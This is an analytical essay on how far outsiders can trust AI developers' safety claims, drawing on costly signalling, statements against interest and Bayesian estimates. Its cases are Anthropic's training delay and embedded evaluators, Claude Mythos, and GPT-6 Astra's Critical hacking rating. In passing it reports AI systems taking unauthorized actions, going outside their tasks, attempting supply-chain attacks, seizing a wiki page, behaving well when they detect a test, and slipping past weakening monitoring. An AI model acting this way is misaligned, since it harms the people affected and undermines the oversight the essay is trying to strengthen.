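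A developer can have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and still not be safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". On that view, Anthropic's assurances that its models are safe could deserve a smaller discount than its competitors' even if its critics are right that it should not be building these models at all.

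## Actions that cost the developer something

A developer can also try to earn trust by doing something expensive, such as postponing a product. An action that would be more expensive for a careless developer than for a careful one is a *costly signal*, and it helps outsiders tell the two apart, which expense alone does not do.

### When an expensive action is informative

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out the condition using the example of a degree. Suppose able workers produce 2 and less able ones produce 1, and employers can't tell which is which. Suppose also that a degree teaches nothing useful, and that getting one takes effort equivalent to 0.75 for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, a degree raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worth the effort only for able workers. Employers can then rely on a degree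 as a sign of ability.

Suppose being believed is worth 3 to an AI developer. If an action costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one 5, only the careful one takes it, so a reader can tell them apart. The reader learns nothing if the action costs both of them 1, or if it costs the careful developer 1 and the careless one 2, because in either case both gain by taking it.

So the cost to a careless developer has to exceed what it would gain from being believed, and that gain is greater for a larger company. If being believed became worth 6, the careless developer would pay 5 too. A sacrifice that was convincing from a small start-up may therefore mean little from a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

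In practice no action separates developers perfectly. Suppose 80% of careful developers would take a certain action and 20% of careless ones would. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a reader who thought a company 50% likely to be careful should think it 80% likely after seeing it take the action. This is evidence about the company, so it affects her belief about a model mainly through *h*, the chance of a faithful report. If careful companies report faithfully 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, her *h* rises from 0.60 to 0.78. Given a test as accurate as the disinterested tester's, the company's next all-clear would raise her belief that a model is safe from 0.70 to 0.88, compared with 0.83 if *h* had stayed at 0.60.

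### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies a scheme from international relations to AI. It describes four ways a government or company can gain credibility by giving something up or risking a loss.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Promising publicly to test models |
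| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Building large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, as the commitment continues | Accounting continuously for the chips in a data centre |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

Tying hands can meet Spence's condition even if the penalty for breaking a promise is the same for every developer, because a careless developer is more likely to incur it. Suppose the penalty is 10, and a careful developer has a 10% chance of breaking the promise while a careless one has a 50% chance. Their expected penalties are then 1 and 5. But if developers can rewrite the promise and lose only 2, the expected penalties fall to 0.2 and 1, and both developers will make the promise. Anthropic's repeated revisions of its scaling policy therefore make its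 later promises less informative.

Sunk costs are harder to interpret, since a test facility costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. Building one can still be evidence of care if a careful developer gains more from it. For example, a careless company might expect an accident to destroy its reputation within a year or two, which would leave it less time to benefit from any trust the facility earned. Reducible costs, which a developer can later recoup, are weaker evidence still. Research into how models work, for example, also helps a company build better products.

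Imbrie and colleagues treated Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as a signal of restraint, one that cost the company revenue over time. Anthropic had an early version in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The researchers thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was a less effective signal of commitment to safety. The card described the model's dangerous behaviour, and publishing it took time and risked bad publicity, but the launch of ChatGPT had already set off a rush among competitors. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and The New York Times later reported that Altman had complained to her about the comparison.

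Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude looks more expensive now than it probably did in 2022, when few people expected chatbots to earn billions of dollars. To judge a company's motives, a reader needs to know what it expected to lose. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up a modest lead in a small market, and a less careful company might have done the same.

### Anthropic delays a training run

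On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). An earlier pause in some of Anthropic's training did follow incidents (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

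Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

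Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI may advance, reached a much smaller number. In their model, Anthropic's postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

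These two estimates are compatible, because Amodei was describing what the delay costs Anthropic and the forecasters were estimating how much time it gives everyone else. Spence's condition depends on the cost. A degree in his model is a good signal even though it teaches nothing, so a delay could be good evidence that a company is careful even if it does little for safety.

However, the forecast also gives some reason to think the delay will hurt Anthropic less than its length suggests. If research continues, the training run that starts in January can include whatever Anthropic's researchers learn in the meantime. The resulting model should be better than the one they would have started in November, so Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of its lead.

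The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

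Häggström calculated a total of 84 days of waiting by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He considers even that total hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop.

All of these estimates assume that Anthropic keeps waiting, but it adopted the 14-day wait "as an experiment". It can end an experiment without breaking a promise, so it has barely committed itself. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not adopted that for itself.

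A six-week delay would lose a careless developer about as much business as a careful one. The delay could still help distinguish them, because a careful developer values the safety work it allows. If the delay costs each developer 5 units in lost business, and the careful one values the extra safety at 4 units while the careless one doesn't value it at all, the net cost is 1 unit for the careful developer and 5 for the careless one.

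Spending on alignment is better evidence that a developer cares about safety than spending on security is. The weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, so a developer that cared only about money would also want to stop competitors from stealing them. Better alignment has some commercial value too, since customers want models that follow instructions, but a careless company would be more willing to put off work on it.

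### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement, by roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and 15.86% by the close (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*). The company's market value grew by $190 billion, according to a Korean market report (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

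It is much less clear that the delay caused the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that the shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) linked Monday's gains to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. 정 suggests that the safety measures increased trust in the company, but also that investors were bargain-hunting after the shares fell below their $83 offer price the week before. Other AI companies also did well that Monday, with Alphabet up 7.4%.

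Even a small effect on the share price could have outweighed the cost of the delay. According to an analyst cited by 金融界, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $9.3 billion for six weeks. One percentage point of Monday's rise was worth about $12 billion. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models stay on sale, so the delay threatens only a fraction of the $9.3 billion.

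The rise in Anthropic's share price is not evidence that the delay was a major sacrifice, although Anthropic could not have known that the shares would rise, and a gain for shareholders is not income for the company. A sharp fall with no other bad news would have been better evidence of a high cost.

The timing also limited how much Anthropic risked. It had completed its initial public offering, the largest on record, eleven days earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A fall in the share price would have hurt all shareholders, probably including the company's leaders, but could not have reduced the money Anthropic had already raised.

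Anthropic was also under pressure to act. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A careless company under the same pressure would also have wanted to make a gesture, especially one that required little sacrifice.

### Whether outsiders can confirm the delay

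To confirm the delay, an outsider would need proof that Anthropic had planned to start in November. Outsiders cannot see a training run that has not begun, and developers normally have gaps between runs.

When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter raised this doubt, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and computing power on later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a deception.

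That reply is a convincing argument against outright invention, because many employees would know if there had never been a November date. But Anthropic could exaggerate the sacrifice without inventing a date. The plan might have been tentative, or the run might have slipped for several reasons, including safety. Only a few senior people would know how much each reason mattered, and they could sincerely disagree.

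Suppose a careful company in Anthropic's position would have announced such a delay 60% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. Both figures are guesses. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a reader's belief that the company is careful from 0.50 to 0.67. With the earlier numbers, her belief that a model is safe after the next all-clear would be 0.86 instead of 0.83, so the delay should make her trust Anthropic's reports slightly more.

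Someone with access to Anthropic's planning documents could do better than guess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him describing them as the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

### Making deception easier to catch

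Hosting evaluators is itself a costly signal. It meets Spence's condition well because it mainly hurts companies with something to hide, whereas a delay loses every developer some business.

Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of having a secret that would cost it $20 billion if it came out, and a careless one has a 50% chance. Hosting evaluators raises the chance that such a secret comes out from 1% to 30%. This adds $290 million to the careful developer's expected losses and $2.9 billion to the careless one's. If being believed is worth $1 billion to each, only the careful developer will host evaluators.

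This depends on what the evaluators may publish. If the developer could remove enough from their reports to cut the chance of exposure to 5%, hosting them would add only $400 million to the careless developer's expected losses, so the careless developer would host them too. Hosting evaluators is therefore a poor signal of care when the developer can censor the reports, however much access the evaluators have.

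In October, Anthropic set out terms under which evaluators get deep access to information it considers too sensitive to publish, and share their evidence and conclusions with the public (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

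OpenAI announced its own terms in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both sets of terms improve on METR's June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information. OpenAI's four organisations bring a wider range of skills, and it would be harder to influence all of them than one. But an agreed scope lets the company and the evaluator rule out the most sensitive questions in advance, and a delayed finding may arrive after customers have started using the model. As written, Anthropic's terms for METR are therefore the stronger signal.

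How strong this evidence is depends on how narrow the redactions are, and an early example is mixed. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment. It also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of those eleven weeks fell before Anthropic announced its October terms, so later reports may be fuller.

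METR was still able to publish information that was awkward for its host, Anthropic. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It had cited the lack of a sustained doubling as a reason for placing a model below its danger threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 in the private version of its August report and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

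METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible but left out most of the company's own doubt, and readers would not have known this without an evaluator who had read both versions.

Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic published its terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company because it had too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and because Anthropic could end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies. Its comments on the factor of 2 suggest that these ties do not keep it from criticising Anthropic, although the criticism was fairly mild.

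The point about access is more serious. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can remove its evaluators. Removing them would do Anthropic some harm, because the public would notice and could draw the same conclusion as when a company goes silent about a test it is known to have run. A company with a truly damaging secret might still prefer that harm to being found out, and evaluators most need to catch companies like that.

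### Who paid, and would a careless developer have paid too?

When a developer presents an action as proof that it takes safety seriously, readers can ask who lost something by it, whether outsiders can see the loss, and whether a careless developer would have done the same. Anthropic's November essay described several other steps that readers can test this way.

| Step | Who paid | Can outsiders see it? | Would a careless developer do it? |
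|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Anthropic, in lost sales | They can see the absence of launches, but not which models were ready | Possibly, if it feared a scandal or a lawsuit |
| Moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work | Anthropic, in slower progress on new models | Only partly, but many employees could contradict it | Less likely |
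| Finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems | Anthropic, though its own models did much of the work | No | Yes, to protect its own property |

Amodei presented the release pause and the training delay as separate decisions, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay in releasing the company's latest model. The difference matters because a company loses sales at once when it holds back a finished model, but only months later, if at all, when it starts a training run late. However, Amodei also wrote that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. Releasing those models anyway could have exposed Anthropic to heavy losses in court, so even a careless company might have waited.

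The staff moves are probably the most informative of the three steps. Nolan reports that they include several senior leaders from the teams that build Anthropic's models, and that dozens of other employees had already moved indefinitely. Few people have their skills, so a company that cared only about staying ahead would be reluctant to take them off its next model. The main doubt is that some of their work may improve the product as much as its safety, because alignment includes how well a model follows its users' instructions.

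A reader usually can't tell from the action alone why a company took it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. Readers can compare the action with what other developers did under similar pressure. If most of them did the same thing, readers learn little about any of them from it.

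Amodei wants competitors to copy Anthropic's practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. If he is right, attracting staff offsets part of the cost of such practices, and the industry may become safer as they spread. But they will then be weaker evidence that any particular company is careful, because careless companies will have adopted them too.

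## When a developer says its own product is dangerous

A statement, like an action, can harm the person who makes it. People often give such a *statement against interest* extra weight because of that harm. A company has an obvious motive to call its product safe and seemingly none to call it dangerous, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that it had built a model capable of serious harm. How much extra weight those warnings deserve depends on whether they really hurt the companies.

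### What courts and historians look for

American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Federal rules make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The speaker also needs first-hand knowledge. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, held that judges often have to analyse both the circumstances and the precise nature of the statement.

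In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had caught a driver with 19 kilograms of cocaine. He admitted carrying it but told investigators that it belonged to another man. The admission hurt him, but blaming someone else might have earned him a lighter sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must assess each remark separately, because accompanying a confession does not make a remark any more reliable.

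Historians also tend to trust a source that reports something embarrassing to its author, but they have to work out what the author found embarrassing. Two days after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre began in 1572, Charles IX of France told the Paris parlement that he had ordered it. He may have made this apparently damaging confession because he would rather look ruthless than admit that he had lost control of his capital.

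Some AI warnings have the same ambiguity. A developer that says its model can break into well-defended networks is describing a danger, but also a product that security firms and armies might want to buy. Anthropic's admission that its biological-weapons filters had not covered contractors' conversations is much closer to a car maker admitting that its brakes fail, since neither admission would attract customers.

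### What a warning can earn, and what it can cost

In September 2026 the warnings became calls to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make the companies' safety frameworks mandatory. Six days later Amodei proposed that developers improve their models more slowly. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet. That weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause.

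Critics see several ways for AI companies to profit from calling their own products dangerous, one of which is advertising. *Against credulous AI hype* calls model releases and their documents "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors". Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wants readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until outsiders can verify them.

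Critics also suspect developers of seeking regulation that burdens rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who calls this "regulatory capture", has also dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Donald Trump is foolish to say that no rules are needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI.

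Like Sacks, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley has argued that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' lead, according to Olson. Gavin Baker believed that Amodei was sincere but would benefit, and objected to having "a few humans in control of intelligence". Amodei's essay gives these critics some support. He argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the companies would give up little if they all adopted the proposal.

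Amodei answers that Anthropic has kept informing the public about risks and advocating regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". In August, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades, and said that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not repair it. He has also denied wanting to shut out cheaper competitors. In Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), he insists that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open models, and calls the less capable ones "a public good". But he did not join Google and OpenAI in signing an open letter about open models, and he still wanted tighter controls on whatever could make powerful models dangerous.

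OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models. She said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

Warnings can hurt the company that issues them. A company that has called its model dangerous in writing will struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. Customers may hesitate to buy from it, and regulators may scrutinize it. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* notes that the EU was reportedly in talks with Anthropic over the dangers of its model Mythos. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June two policy analysts described the takedown of an Anthropic model as an "escalation of government intervention", though the government may have had reasons unrelated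 to the company's warnings. But a company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to describe its risks, because investors can sue over dangers it left out.

How much an admission hurts or helps a company depends on what it admits. Saying that AI is dangerous does a company little harm relative to its rivals, because the claim applies to every developer, but admitting that its own safeguard was switched off hurts only that company.

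### How a publicity motive weakens a warning

Suppose a reader thinks a model is 30% likely to be dangerous. A company that would rather keep quiet might warn her 50% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a warning would raise her estimate to about 81%. If warnings also attract publicity, the company might issue them 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is then only 2, and a warning would raise her estimate to about 46%, even though the company warns about more of the real dangers.

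For comparison, the disinterested tester in the earlier example fails 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones.

| Who gives the warning | Warns if dangerous | Warns if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the danger, from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested tester | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.89 |
| Company that would rather keep quiet | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Company that gains publicity | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.46 |

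The discount is about 7 points for the reluctant company and 42 for the one that gains publicity. A reader who thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely should average their chances of issuing a warning, not their ratios. That gives a 65% chance of a warning if the danger is real and 22.5% if it isn't, for a ratio of 2.9 and a belief of 0.55 that the danger is real. This is close to the result for the publicity-seeking company because that company would issue most of the false warnings.

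Newport's near-total discount would be right if developers warned about harmless models almost as often as dangerous ones. At least one past warning now looks excessive. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it about nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI has had a "Critical" category since it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and it rated no model Critical for hacking until Astra. If OpenAI used the rating mainly for publicity, it would probably have applied it sooner.

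### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

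Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had not published the evidence outsiders needed to assess such claims. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* makes a similar complaint in detail. The number of flaws appeared in the launch post and the Glasswing announcement, but the 244-page system card included neither a count nor a false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real.

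Outside tests soon supplied some evidence. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10.

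Sceptics could still point to results that looked ordinary. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* noted that on CyberGym, a test of attacks on known flaws, Mythos scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, which put Mythos almost exactly on the existing trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that performed close to GPT-5.5, and several of the tests were too easy to show differences between the best models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Most of them measured *exploit development*, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The April version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from Anthropic, but the institute's tests also showed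 a large improvement.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. However, both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare reported few false alarms overall, which provides some of the information missing from the system card.

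Khlaaf's objection and Anthropic's warning were therefore compatible. In April outsiders lacked the evidence to confirm a leap in hacking ability, and by June they had good evidence for half of it. A reader who took the lack of evidence in April as proof of hype would have been wrong.

The restriction on access is harder to interpret. Anthropic lost sales because of it, but PRmoment points out that scarcity can make a product feel more important. The restriction also lasted only about two months in practice, because in June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better than the Preview. During those months, Anthropic had to investigate reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, and these reports cast some doubt on its ability to control who used the model.

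### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

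OpenAI based the rating partly on Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. It also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Two days later, OpenAI listed the same perfect score on Astra's launch page, alongside its results in mathematics and computer use. Because OpenAI also used the score to promote Astra, publishing it was not clearly against the company's interest.

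The first outside evidence was mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests the firm ran with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which casts some doubt on a rating defined by attacks on hardened targets.

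In December the UK's AI Security Institute published stronger support in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers a simulated company network with stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The details come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
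|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Irregular's finding doesn't contradict this, because the two tests mostly relate to different parts of OpenAI's definition of Critical. Irregular's challenges relate mostly to finding unknown flaws, while the institute's network relates to carrying out a whole attack.

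The institute's test was limited because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. But the institute had no model to sell, and a perfect record on a network that Sol never broke into is hard to attribute to the error alone. A reader who had given OpenAI's warning a ratio of 2 in September should have become much more confident in December.

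### Three claims in one announcement

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra was powerful, that it was dangerous, and that OpenAI had it under control. A reader should follow the Supreme Court's approach and assess each claim separately.

| Claim | What OpenAI gains if people believe it | Later outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is far better at hacking than Sol | Sales | Irregular and the UK institute both found a large improvement |
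| Astra is dangerous enough to rate Critical | Publicity and a case for rules, at the price of delays and legal risk | The UK institute's December results support it |
| Astra's safeguards are good enough for release | Permission, under its own framework, to start selling | Mixed |

The claim that Astra is powerful needs only a modest discount, despite the sales motive, because customers and testers can quickly expose an exaggeration. The claim that it is dangerous needs a discount between those for a company seeking publicity and a company making the claim reluctantly, because the rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The claim that it is under control needs the same full discount as any ordinary assurance of safety.

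The December tests did not measure control, because the institute switched off the safeguards against hacking. But Astra went outside its task in 12% of the institute's earlier simulations. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports gaps in monitoring.

When a developer admits that its product is dangerous, a reader should become only slightly more confident in its claim that the danger is under control. Suppose she thinks OpenAI is 50% likely to report its safety tests faithfully, and that a faithful company would have announced the Critical rating 80% of the time and an unfaithful one 60%. The announcement then raises her *h* from 0.50 to 0.57. If OpenAI's tests are as accurate as the disinterested tester's, its report that the safeguards work would raise her belief that they do from 0.70 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 without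 the announcement.

An admission that a safeguard is failing is more informative. OpenAI's September announcement relied partly on monitoring Astra's chain of thought. Five days later, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". His statement undercut OpenAI's assurance and made Astra no more attractive to customers, so it comes closer to what the hearsay rule requires. It did, however, support his case for regulation. Companies don't always volunteer such facts. Kahn reports that in early September evidence emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, which the company had not disclosed.

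If the warning is true, the assurance also matters more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that Mythos was both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. A 5% chance that safeguards fail matters much more for a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 than for Sol, which never managed to. A reader who accepts the Critical rating should therefore want stronger evidence of control for Astra than for Sol.

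## Release deadlines and short testing periods

Gathering evidence that a model is under control takes time, and a release date limits how much time a developer has. Even honest, competent testers can fail to find a problem because they had to stop too early.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model has a hidden hazard, such as a reliable way round its safeguards, that testers find on average once in 20 *tester-days*. A tester-day is one person's work for one day. If every day gives them the same chance of finding the hazard, then after *d* tester-days:

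chance of missing the hazard = *e*<sup>−*d*/20</sup>

where *e* is about 2.718. Five tester-days miss the hazard 78% of the time, and sixty miss it 5% of the time. The table shows what a clean result does to the belief of a reader who thought it 10% likely that the hazard existed, assuming that testers never report a hazard that isn't there.

| Tester-days | Chance of missing the hazard | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Belief in the hazard, from 10% |
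|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 1.3 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 61% | 1.6 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 37% | 2.7 | 3.9% |
| 40 | 14% | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 20 | 0.6% |

These figures assume that the developer reports the result faithfully. If *h*, the chance of a faithful report, is 0.9, the reader's belief falls to 8.2% after five tester-days and 1.6% after sixty. The discount for the developer's stake is about 0.2 points after five tester-days and 1 point after sixty. Five tester-days produce so little information that it hardly matters whether the developer reports the result honestly.

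Some hazards are harder to find than others. If half take 4 tester-days to find on average and half take 36, the overall average is still 20, but a test of five tester-days misses 58% of the hazards and a test of sixty misses 9%. Short tests miss fewer hazards than the simple formula predicts, because they catch the easy ones, and long tests miss more. Extra time may not help at all if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well as a result.

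### Why calendar days are a poor measure

The length of a testing period means little unless the reader also knows how many people worked in it and for how long. Twelve people working for five days put in as many tester-days as three people working for twenty. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three of its experts spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the models by hand, which is less than three eight-hour tester-days over eight calendar days. With that much work, they would have an 87% chance of missing a hazard that takes an average of 20 tester-days to find. SecureBio also ran a large set of automated tests, so its total effort was greater. But it did not systematically test for jailbreaks, and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards.

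Adding testers does not help if they cannot use the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single connection and soon reach its usage cap. Twelve testers who share a connection fast enough for three will produce about three testers' worth of results.

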